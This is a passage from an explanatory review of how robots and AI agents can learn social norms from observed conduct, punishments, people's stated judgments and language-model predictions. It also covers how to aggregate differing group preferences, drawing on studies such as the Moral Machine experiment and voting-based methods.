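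(1/4)³ / (1/12)³ = (12/4)³ = 27

The evidence favors the narrow rule by 27 to 1, because under the broad rule it would be quite a coincidence that all three people brought something hot. A robot that began with even odds would now be 96% sure of the narrow rule. If it had begun by thinking the broad rule was nine times as likely, it would now be 75% sure of the narrow one. If the staff then corrected someone for a cold sandwich, that would disprove the narrow rule.

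The result depends on the examples being random. If the staff dislike all eating in the lounge but speak up only when someone could get scalded, three examples involving hot food are weak evidence of what the rule covers.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the principle with the Hibbles and Glerks, the invented groups from Roberts, Gelman and Ho's research. They showed 480 adults and 120 children four violations of a clothing rule, all by members of one group, and asked whether the rule also applied to the other group. If the offenders' group made up a fifth of the island, the evidence favored a rule for that group alone by 625 to 1 (5⁴).

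| Offenders' group as share of island | Formula: rule covers both groups | Adults who applied it to the other group | Children who did (ages 5 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults were sensitive to the size of the group, as the principle predicts, but they extended the rule far more often than the formula did. Partington and colleagues conclude that people lean toward rules that apply to everyone. A machine also needs some bias of this kind. If it starts by treating every rule as equally likely, it will always select the narrowest rule that fits, which is one that forbids only the examples it has already seen.

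People could get such expectations from experience with other rules. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) taught some people three rules that forbade both causing an outcome and allowing it. These people were then more likely to think that a new rule also forbade both.

A robot that only watches has a further problem, because it mostly sees permitted actions. The same arithmetic then favors the smallest set of permitted actions, and therefore the broadest prohibition. Scheutz and Little's program infers this broadest prohibition. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes other methods, which look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations well.

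The size principle also doesn't correct for bad examples. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) points out that a child's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which may not be a good guide to ethics.

### Penalties or rules?

Kasenberg and colleagues describe the choice between learning norms and learning a reward as a "normative wager." If demonstrators follow norms that depend on the past, a reward learner may be unable to represent them, as with the care robot that had to remember whether a patient had consented. If the demonstrators are only maximizing a reward, a norm learner might still do well enough.

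To test the second half of the wager, they assigned an agent random rewards for the squares of a 4-by-4 grid and had a norm learner watch it. The learner looked for short logical formulas that the agent's behavior satisfied much better than random wandering would. In many of the 50 trials, following these formulas earned nearly as much reward as the agent had.

This is weaker support for rules than it looks. Kasenberg and colleagues did not show that the norm learner could find the consent rule, and they say the search would take a long time. The grid result also counts partly against rules, because the learner found "norms" where there were none.

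Rule learners seem to need less data and computing time. Scheutz and Little's program learned its shopping obligations from two trips, while inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours to find a reward for walking to the baskets. That reward was about 1,000 for getting there and −1 for each step, which doesn't help anyone who wants to know the norms. But the designers of rule learners narrow the possible rules in advance. Oldenburg and Tan's program was fast partly because it had only 68 rules to consider.

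Whether a norm transfers to a new place probably depends more on the terms used to state it than on its form. "Pay before leaving" makes sense in any shop, but "go north from this square" is useless in a shop with a different layout. Similarly, a penalty for stepping between people who are talking works in any room, whereas Guo and colleagues' waiter had a separate feature for each guest and would need new weights for a bigger party.

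Rules are easier to read than penalties, but some norms are hard to put into words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of how far apart people stand in conversation. A penalty that grows as a robot gets closer to someone could capture this norm without anyone having to state the right distance.

When norms conflict, a robot that represents them as penalties adds up the penalties and acts. This always gives an answer, but Alcaraz warns that people can't tell which norm such a system favors. Scheutz and Little add that the robot can't explain its choice, because it has no record that two norms were in conflict. Explicit rules make the conflict visible but may leave the robot with no permitted action. In earlier work, Scheutz and Kasenberg dealt with this by giving each rule a weight and having the agent suspend rules as little and as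 briefly as possible.

Suppose a robot must either step between two people who are talking, which has a weight of 3 per step, or block a doorway, which has a weight of 1 per step. If the choice is between one step between the talkers and a two-step wait in the doorway, it should wait, because the penalty is 2 instead of 3. If the wait would last four steps, it should walk between them. So rule learners need numbers too, and a readable rule with a learned weight is probably the best choice for most norms that people can put into words.

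### What both kinds of learner miss

Rule learners are no better than reward learners at learning a norm that depends on a missing feature. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their rule learner needs a list of relevant facts. If the robot's sensors don't register whether the bathroom is occupied, it can learn neither a penalty nor a rule about walking in on people.

Strict rule learners and reward learners also mistake habits for norms. If the nurses always turn left at the linen cupboard because it is quicker, a strict rule learner will treat turning left as a duty, and a reward learner may penalize turning right. Including demonstrators with other errands would help, since some of them will turn right. Habits that everyone shares are harder to distinguish from norms.

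Rules that nobody had occasion to break are even harder to infer. The staff may have a rule against reading residents' mail, but if no mail was lying around during the recordings, their behavior looks the same with or without the rule. A Bayesian learner's probability for the rule would stay where it started. Scheutz and Little's program would forbid touching the mail because nobody did it, but it would also forbid pulling the fire alarm for the same reason.

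People fill such gaps with a default. In the *Unspoken Rules* (2018) experiments, people who had learned prohibitions assumed everything else was allowed, while people who had learned permissions assumed everything else was forbidden. Those who had learned one of each tended to assume other actions were allowed, but people were less inclined to assume this when an action could cause harm. A robot could use the same default, but it would need to know what counts as harm, and it can't learn that from recordings in which nobody gets hurt.

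## Learning from reprimands, penalties and stated judgments

If every nurse turns left at the linen cupboard, more video of nurses turning left will not show whether anyone would mind a right turn. Even where there is a norm, following it is weak evidence of approval, because people often follow norms they do not endorse, as *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out. The robot could wait until somebody turns right and watch how the others react, or its builder could ask the staff. Both are harder than filming a corridor, because a reaction requires somebody to break the rule in front of somebody willing to object, and questions take up people's time.

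Reactions also give an agent a reason to comply. Oldenburg and Tan's apple-eating agents learned rules without any punishment, but had a built-in penalty for breaking them. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that agents without this penalty might comply because they expect others to punish them.

### Learning what gets punished

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn which behavior their group punishes and earn a bonus for punishing it too. A sanction is a visible penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a violation. Here, it is a zap from a beam in a video game. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. If the agent is zapped again soon afterward, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

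Whenever one agent has another in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. It counts firing as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives all of these records.

Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from a single picture of the scene how likely the group is to punish. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when the estimate is at least 50% and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping when it is lower. The agent gets no direct reward for obeying, but it learns to obey because the others zap it when it doesn't.

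Most groups let many violations pass, so it matters how the classifier handles rare punishment. In training, Vinitsky and colleagues gave the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight. Suppose the records cover 1,000 chances to zap. In 100 of them the target was an idler, which had been eating without working, and the others fired 30 times. In the remaining 900 the target was a worker, and the others fired 18 times. Idlers then make up 30/48 (62.5%) of the punished cases and 70/952 (7.4%) of the unpunished ones. The best estimate for an idler is:

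0.625 / (0.625 + 0.074) ≈ 0.89

For a worker it is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.926), or about 0.29. The agent learns that the group disapproves of idling even though idling went unpunished 70% of the time. In effect, the classifier identifies whatever the group punishes more often than average.

The researchers tested these agents in two games that reward a group for working and for agreeing on which work to do. In one, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of each color grow faster the more of that color there are, so everyone gains if the group plants a single color, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. In the other game, agents clean up two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster the more the group concentrates on cleaning up one kind. In both games an agent's color shows what work it did last, which makes idle agents easy to spot.

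Groups with the classifier earned more reward than groups of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, even after accounting for the reward they lost by being punished. In the berry game, one color came to fill more than half the field on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, but the agents were using the beam differently.

However, some groups settled on a bad norm. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue berries early on, punishment could keep the group planting blue berries, which nobody preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

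The method also worked well only when the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued, earnings rose and then fell. The researchers are not sure why, but one of their explanations is that punishment may have eliminated some behavior, so the classifiers saw no more examples of it, lost what they had learned about it, and allowed it to return. A care robot could have the same problem in a well-run home where months go by without a reprimand.

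Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with the full records. A robot that relies on its own camera would have the same disadvantage, because it would see few reprimands.

### Rules with no obvious point

Some norms, such as dress codes, are hard to infer from conduct because following them does nobody any material good. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these norms "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, though they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. Obeying an important rule, such as one against speeding, directly benefits someone else.

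The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An agent that worked out what arrows are for would probably make fewer of them and skip the smoke. But the Awá mock the one man whose arrows are too long and have bright feathers, and this mockery is better evidence of a norm than anything about how the arrows fly.

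Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people see whether their group still enforces its rules. They simulated groups of 100 members who kept deciding whether to stay. When an important rule was at stake, a member in the role of victim gained 1 if the bystander punished violations and lost 1 otherwise, so staying was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. When a silly rule was at stake, the victim neither gained nor lost anything but still learned whether the bystander was a punisher.

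If 60% of members punish, an important interaction is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the victim on average. The researchers made members very unsure of this percentage, so a run of bad luck could make them leave. Where 90% of interactions involved silly rules, members saw ten bystanders for every important interaction. About 75% of these groups lasted for 250 important interactions per member, with around 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members punished, which made leaving the right decision, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

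This works only if silly rules place little burden on the group. In the simulation, punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they will punish. At 0.02 per interaction, they lose 0.2 over ten interactions, which is as much as the average victim gains from one important interaction. At that rate, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when members already had a good idea of how many others punished.

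Silly rules can also give agents practice at punishing. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), eight agents at a time played a game with 24 colors of berry, each worth 4 points. One color was poisonous. Eating it did not affect an agent's score for 100 steps, but after that every berry the agent ate was worth only 1 point. Groups without any rule never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came so long after eating it.

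Other groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. The game marked any agent that ate one, and the others could see the mark. A zapped agent lost 35 points, and the agent that zapped it gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not. A third set of groups had this taboo and another on a harmless berry.

Agents with two taboos at first ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more than agents with only the useful taboo. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, and they avoided poison better throughout. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into zapping innocent agents, but groups with two did not. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more in the third and fourth of ten training periods, but not by the end, possibly because the extra punishment reduced their earnings.

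In Köster and colleagues' experiment, the game marked the offenders and rewarded other agents for punishing them, so the agents did not have to discover the norms. The experiment is evidence about how agents learn to enforce and obey rules they can already recognize.

A robot that learns from reprimands also has to learn which rules matter most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system which treats every enforced rule as equally important will do badly when it can't follow them all. If a robot hurrying to a resident who has fallen can't both keep to one side of the corridor and avoid collisions, it should avoid collisions, but staff may reprimand it in much the same tone for breaking either rule.

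### When punishment misleads

Prejudiced enforcement can produce the same numbers as the example with the idlers. Suppose visitors and residents both eat in the lounge, and the staff scold visitors 30% of the time and residents 2% of the time. The classifier would again give 0.89 and 0.29, with visitors in place of the idlers and residents in place of the workers. Reprimands alone can't distinguish a rule that applies only to visitors from a rule for everyone that the staff enforce mostly against outsiders.

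People also have norms about how to punish, which researchers call metanorms. These vary substantially across societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. A nurse in one care home may tell off a resident who jumps the queue, while a nurse in another may say nothing and complain in the staff room, where no robot is present to observe it. Reactions can also be ambiguous. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers honk both to scold each other and to warn of danger.

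### Asking people for a judgment

Instead of waiting for reprimands, a developer can show people a scene and ask whether it breaks a rule. A seemingly equivalent method is to ask people only about the facts and have a computer apply the rule. For example, if the rule bans large dogs and people say the dog is large, the computer records a violation.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking people whether an item has the features a rule prohibits gives different answers from asking whether it breaks the rule. They made up a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartments and a policy for online comments, each of which prohibited three features. For each policy, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people judged whether each feature was present in an item without seeing the rule, and another twenty saw the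 rule and judged whether the item broke it. The study required 320,000 judgments in all.

| | Dress code and comments | Meals and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often the factual answers implied a violation | Less than 8 percentage points | 15 to 20 percentage points |

The gap was widest for items where people disagreed about the facts. In the meal setting, the two methods produced significantly different verdicts on 63% of those items. Telling the first group what the judgments were about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

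Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can do harm. Suppose someone considers a false accusation three times as bad as a missed violation. If they think there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large, they will call it large, but they will say it breaks the rule only if the chance is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

In all four settings, models trained on the factual answers predicted people's verdicts less accurately than models trained on the verdicts themselves, and were more likely to report violations that people did not see. Training on the factual answers reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. The rules were simple and invented, and all the participants came from one online marketplace, so the gap could be different elsewhere. Still, a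 builder who wants to know what people object to should ask them that directly, and not only ask factual questions such as whether the robot was blocking the doorway.

The question should also mention the robot. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. People rated the same divisions as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. The effect was small, though larger for stingy divisions than for generous ones. Residents might likewise resent a robot for taking a shortcut through the dining room, even if they would accept it from a nurse.

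### Asking a language model

Human judgments are expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to predict them with language models. Earlier projects built special resources for this, including Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday rules of thumb, and Delphi, a model released in 2021 and trained to give moral verdicts on short descriptions of conduct. General-purpose models can now predict many of these judgments without special training.

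Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate some of these were, from 0 to 9, and had language models predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in these averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

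The comparison was not quite fair, because the models had to predict the average rating while the people gave their own. Each scenario had about 40 ratings and the typical standard error was 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. A typical person's own opinion would therefore be roughly 1.6 points from the average, even if they knew exactly what others thought. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly an estimate of what the group thinks, which is partly true but doesn't make the two tasks the same. The 89% is more informative than the comparison with individuals.

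The models also made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. It rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4. Different models tended to make similar errors, so a builder can't expect a second model to catch them all. All the human ratings came from Americans, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with predictions for other societies.

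Language models are less reliable when a builder wants to know what people typically do, because their answers can drift toward what people ought to do. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested this with a made-up hobby called "glubbing." They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, which averaged about 45. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades for more hours, while another gave higher grades for fewer hours. They then asked for the first number that came to mind. The answers averaged 46.7 when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. When they asked for the average instead, GPT-4 got it about right in both versions. Random grades produced no significant shift.

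A second test, with real topics, is less convincing. GPT-4's answers were on the ideal side of its own estimate of the average for 24 of 36 topics, including hours of television and lies told in a week. But many answers were close to 3 whatever the topic, and for calories eaten in a day they averaged 3.7. Since GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for many topics, an answer near 3 would often look like a pull toward the ideal. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, covered 500 concepts and 15 models. It reports that the pull toward the ideal appeared across the models and grew with model size and with training to follow instructions.

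The wording of the question can help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a related failure to instruction tuning. A builder who wants to know how many drivers speed should therefore ask the model for the percentage rather than have it play 100 drivers and count the speeders. It also makes sense to ask about approval separately, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) did by asking models both "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?"

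Language models also overestimate how often people step in against violators, according to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026). A robot that uses a language model to interpret silence could therefore be too quick to conclude that nobody minds. In the earlier example of the speeding driver, one violation without a reaction lowered the probability of a norm only from 50% to 42%. If a language model put the chance of a reaction under a norm at 80% instead of 30%, the same silence would lower the probability to 17%.

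### Combining the evidence

Written rules can fill some of the remaining gaps by stating, for example, a ban on reading residents' mail that nobody had occasion to break. But the rules people enforce can differ from the ones they announce, and applying even a numerical speed limit takes judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention poor visibility and nearby children as factors that might matter. A builder will usually need more than one kind of evidence, and can use each to check the others.

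| Evidence | What it reveals | How it misleads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | What people usually do, and what they give up to do it | Habits look like norms, and people follow norms they dislike | Little beyond recording, if people are already going about their work |
| Sanctions | What some people object to strongly enough to react | Silence can look like approval, and enforcement may fall mostly on outsiders | Somebody has to break the rule and somebody has to object |
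| Stated judgments | What people say they approve of, including in situations that have not come up | Answers depend on the question and on whether a person or a machine is acting | Many people's time, or the errors of a language model |
| Written rules | What an authority has required, including rules nobody has had occasion to break | Rules may be incomplete, out of date or widely ignored | Somebody has to write them, interpret them and keep them current |

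## Whose behavior counts when people differ

The people who provide this evidence can follow different norms, even in the same building. Suppose a builder films residents and staff as they meet head-on in the corridors of the care home. They pass on the right in 60% of the encounters and on the left in the other 40%. Each person walks about 40 cm from the center line, and the robot needs at least 60 cm between its center and a person's to avoid a collision.

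A learner that averages these positions will travel 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40 = 8 cm to the right of the center line. An oncoming person who keeps right will be only 48 cm from the robot's path, and one who keeps left will be 32 cm from it, so the robot hits both. Nobody in the recordings walked down the middle, but a program that minimizes average squared error will choose this path.

If 60% of people keep right and 40% keep left, a robot that copies the majority gets past 60% of the people it meets and runs into the other 40%. A robot that copies people's frequencies, going right at random 60% of the time, does even worse, because it picks the same side as the person coming toward it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

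But perhaps everyone in the east wing keeps right and everyone in the west wing keeps left. A learner can then get past everybody by taking the wing into account, provided the designer included it as a feature.

Accounting for a person's group is harder. If people's habits depended on where they grew up, and both groups used the same corridor, the robot would have to guess each person's background from their appearance. Some guesses would be wrong, and even a correct guess would help little if habits varied more within groups than between them.

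### How much do groups differ?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is one of the largest studies of such differences. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions.

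The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than older ones. Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference or shifted one by as much as 10 percentage points.

Countries differed more clearly. Awad and colleagues scored the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on each of the nine preferences, then repeatedly merged the most similar countries into clusters. This produced a Western cluster that includes North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one. MIT News reported that people in the Southern cluster favored the young more strongly, especially compared with people in the Eastern cluster.

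The clusters can make countries look more opposed than they are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each score around the world average, so the clusters show only where countries lie relative to one another. Two countries can fall into different clusters even though people in both would rather spare the young.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that respondents seemed to want people treated unequally because of how the questions were designed. Respondents had to choose who would die and could not ask the car to treat everyone the same. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, people overwhelmingly chose it.

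Visitors who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it, and the average could hide a large group who did. If everyone had ignored age, the results would have shown no preference about it, but they showed a gap of 49 points. In a straight choice between young and old, that gap means visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. This could happen because nearly everyone leaned toward the young, or because half the visitors always spared them and the other half ignored age.

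Public preference also conflicts with official guidance on self-driving cars. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed rules that prohibit the cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, though they don't argue that governments must follow public opinion.

### Learning generosity from a cooking game

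Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) observed people's behavior in *Culturally-attuned AI*, whereas the Moral Machine collected judgments about crashes that hardly anyone will ever face. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to share more.

Each participant controlled a chef in a video game and had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as much onion soup as possible. A second chef worked in the other half of the kitchen and had to walk further for onions. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between them, but this took time away from their own cooking. Participants did not know that the second chef was a computer program.

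In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then applied inverse reinforcement learning to 2,958 recordings of someone carrying an onion, 476 of which ended at the shared counter. For each group separately, a neural network computed a reward from 18 numbers describing the game, and the program repeatedly adjusted the network to bring the resulting policy closer to that group's behavior.

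An onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants, on a scale where onions in one's own pot were worth 1. The researchers tried both rewards in six new kitchens without further training, and in all six, sharing had a higher relative value under the reward learned from Latino participants.

They also tried a game about money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent, while both had unpredictable expenses. The agent with the "Latino" reward donated more often. But this required the researchers to decide by hand that onions in the pot corresponded to having money. They also never had people play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two agents behaved like the groups they had learned from. One reason for doubt, which Oliveira and colleagues cite,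 is that Maasai men played a trust game differently when it was described in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

The first result also needs care because people within each group differed a lot. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, more than twice the gap between the groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants and 22% of the White ones, and gender also appeared to affect sharing, so ethnicity may not account for the whole gap.

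Recent experience also affected how much people shared. In the second round, participants took the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them got help from the other chef. Those who got help shared about twice as much in the third round as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. By then the difference between the ethnic groups was no longer statistically significant. A robot that assumed a fixed level of generosity for each ethnic group would often be wrong about individuals.

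The learned rewards also reflect only how much each group shared, not whether people thought they ought to share.

### Learning about individuals and groups together

A program can give each person their own weights and use the group only as a starting point. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) does this with Moral Machine data. In the model, a person has a weight for each of 18 features, such as being young or being a doctor. The weights add up to a value for each outcome, and the larger the difference in value between two outcomes, the more likely the person is to choose the one with the higher value.

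Each person's weights wᵢ come from a bell curve centered on the group's weights:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here Σ describes how much members of the group differ and which weights tend to go together. For instance, someone who highly values saving babies probably also highly values saving pregnant women. The program infers the group's weights and each person's weights together, so evidence about one person also improves the estimates for the others.

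A simpler version could help the care robot. Say residents on average want it to take 6 extra steps to avoid walking through a conversation. Their wishes have a variance of 4, and a single observation of one resident is a noisy measure with a variance of 16. A new resident's first two observations average 12 steps. The best estimate weighs each source by its reliability:

(2/16 × 12 + 1/4 × 6) / (2/16 + 1/4) = 8

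After 20 observations with the same average, the estimate rises to 11. The robot's estimate starts at the group's norm and moves toward the individual's as evidence accumulates.

Kim and colleagues tested their model on samples of 4 to 128 people. It learned from eight of each person's judgments and predicted the next five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew, and it did better than models that gave everyone the same weights or treated each person in isolation.

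The model is less accurate for unusual people, because it pulls its estimates of them toward the group average until it has enough data on them. A single bell curve also fits the corridor example badly, because its center would lie between the people who keep right and the people who keep left. The program would need to account for two groups, but in this test Kim and colleagues treated everyone in a sample as one group.

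*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects more broadly that the model measures what people prefer, not what is moral. Kim and colleagues also leave open how a machine should act once it learns that people's weights differ.

### Letting someone choose the trade-off

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator and combines them in a weighted sum. The program learns the weights from a person who compares pairs of recordings of the agent's behavior and picks the better one in each pair.

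For example, the day staff may value speed and the night staff quiet. Recording A scores 3 on the day staff's reward and 1 on the night staff's, while recording B scores 1 and 3. If the right weights are 0.8 for the day staff and 0.2 for the night staff, A is worth 2.6 in total and B is worth 1.4. The probability of preferring A is then:

e^2.6 / (e^2.6 + e^1.4) ≈ 77%

With the weights reversed, the probability that the manager of the home prefers A is 23%. If the manager does prefer A, that answer multiplies the odds in favor of the first set of weights by about 3.3, and three such answers multiply them by 37. The program searches for pairs where either answer would rule out many possible weights, so it needs few questions.

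Peschl and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent could deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, and could break vases by stepping on them. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. After 25 answers from a program rather than a person, the agent usually did the three jobs in close to the requested proportions.

In another simulation, the MORAL agent had to rescue six people and fight a fire. It saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. A method that learned one reward from 1,000 answers saved almost as many people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. However, this method lacked the demonstrations and the ready-made reward for firefighting that MORAL had.

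The method can protect norms that all the demonstrators share. When the answers favored breaking vases, the agent still learned to avoid breaking them, because both learned rewards discouraged breakage and the program does not allow negative weights. But this held only when the agent had no other goal. In runs that also rewarded deliveries, regardless of broken vases, the agent broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased.

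The method uses one person's answers to settle the trade-off, so the manager in this example has more influence than any of the demonstrators. The resulting compromise suits the manager but may not suit the night staff.

### Letting models vote

Another option is to give everyone a vote. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the Moral Machine data to build a system in which models of people vote on their behalf. The program learned a set of weights for each of 1.3 million visitors, from about 14 choices per person, and then averaged the weights. When faced with a dilemma, the car scores each option with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

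They averaged the weights in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run a million models. They also proved that, with these averages, any common voting rule would select the option with the highest score, so designers don't need to argue about which rule to use.

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the shortcut agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but this agreement isn't evidence that the individual models are accurate. With 30 choices per voter, a simulation with known preferences found the right winner 84.3% of the time, and the real visitors had made fewer than half as many choices.

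Averaging weights is safer than averaging actions. Suppose people who keep right give the right side a weight of +1 and people who keep left give it −1. In the corridor, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the robot keeps right instead of heading down the middle. But it is still just following the majority's norm, and it will still run into people in the west wing.

### When should the majority decide?

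None of these methods can determine whose norm should govern. Kim and colleagues' model needs someone to define the group, MORAL needs someone to answer its questions, and a voting system needs an electorate.

The case for following the majority is strongest when people mainly need to act alike. Which side people keep to in the east wing hardly matters, so even a newcomer who is used to keeping left is better off if everyone there, including the robot, keeps right.

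Some researchers also hope that a majority will be wiser than its members. Noothigattu and colleagues quote the suggestion that individual moral mistakes may cancel out in the aggregate. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that morality is unlike the contest in which the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox, because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that most people share, and the paper notes that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views.

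Averaging can look like a compromise that gives a minority its fair share, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that it gives less. They analyzed Noothigattu and colleagues' method for a population with two groups, each of which has a single set of weights. If φ is the angle between the two sets of weights and α is the minority's share of the population, their analysis implies that the minority wins this fraction of the disputed cases:

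(1/φ) × arctan[α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)]

Groups whose weights are at right angles agree on half of all choices. At 150 degrees, they agree on only one in six.

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups agree on half of all choices | Disputes it wins if they agree on one in six |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 26% |
| 20% | 16% | 6% |

So the minority loses most when the groups disagree most. These figures also assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly. If people exaggerate to pull the average their way, the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel out the minority. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups' reports reach an equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. The reports never reach one when the groups are close in size and nearly opposed.

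Other voting methods have their own problems. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive for individuals to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the preferences of a randomly chosen person gives the minority its exact share and rewards honesty, but economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance. A robot that chose its side of the corridor this way for each encounter would be back at 52%.

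Real groups are less uniform than those in this model, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the unfairness would remain in more complicated cases. They conclude that better voting rules will not be enough and that people also need ways to debate conflicting values.

### Local norms and the people they wrong

A local community often has a better claim to set a robot's norms than a larger majority elsewhere. Its members have to live with the robot, and they know things about the place that outsiders don't. Oliveira and colleagues compare the robot to a child who learns the values of the culture it grows up in. This clearly makes sense for customs that vary between countries, such as how close to stand to a stranger.

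Whose behavior should count is less clear for serious moral questions. *The Relativistic Car* considers two cultures that disagree about whether an act is right. A relativist can say the act is right for members of one culture and wrong for members of the other. A universalist has to say it is right for both or wrong for both, so one culture must be mistaken. A builder can ignore this dispute when the question is which side of a corridor to use, but not when a local norm wrongs some of the people who live under it.

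Suppose the staff of one home always serve Roma residents last, and nobody else there objects. A robot that learns from them will do the same. Conditioning on place, which solved the problem in the corridor, makes things worse here because it excludes recordings from other homes that might have diluted the prejudice. Reprimands would not correct the robot either if the staff scolded anyone who changed the order.

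Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method could learn prejudice and suggest filtering what the agent learns and does. Such filters are probably necessary, but as with the shoplifter, the standard has to come from outside the demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues also apply outside limits first, and their system holds a vote only when legal constraints do not settle what the car should do. Someone must still decide which law applies and whose reading of it to follow, and national authorities can disagree even about speeding.

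### People who never appear in the data

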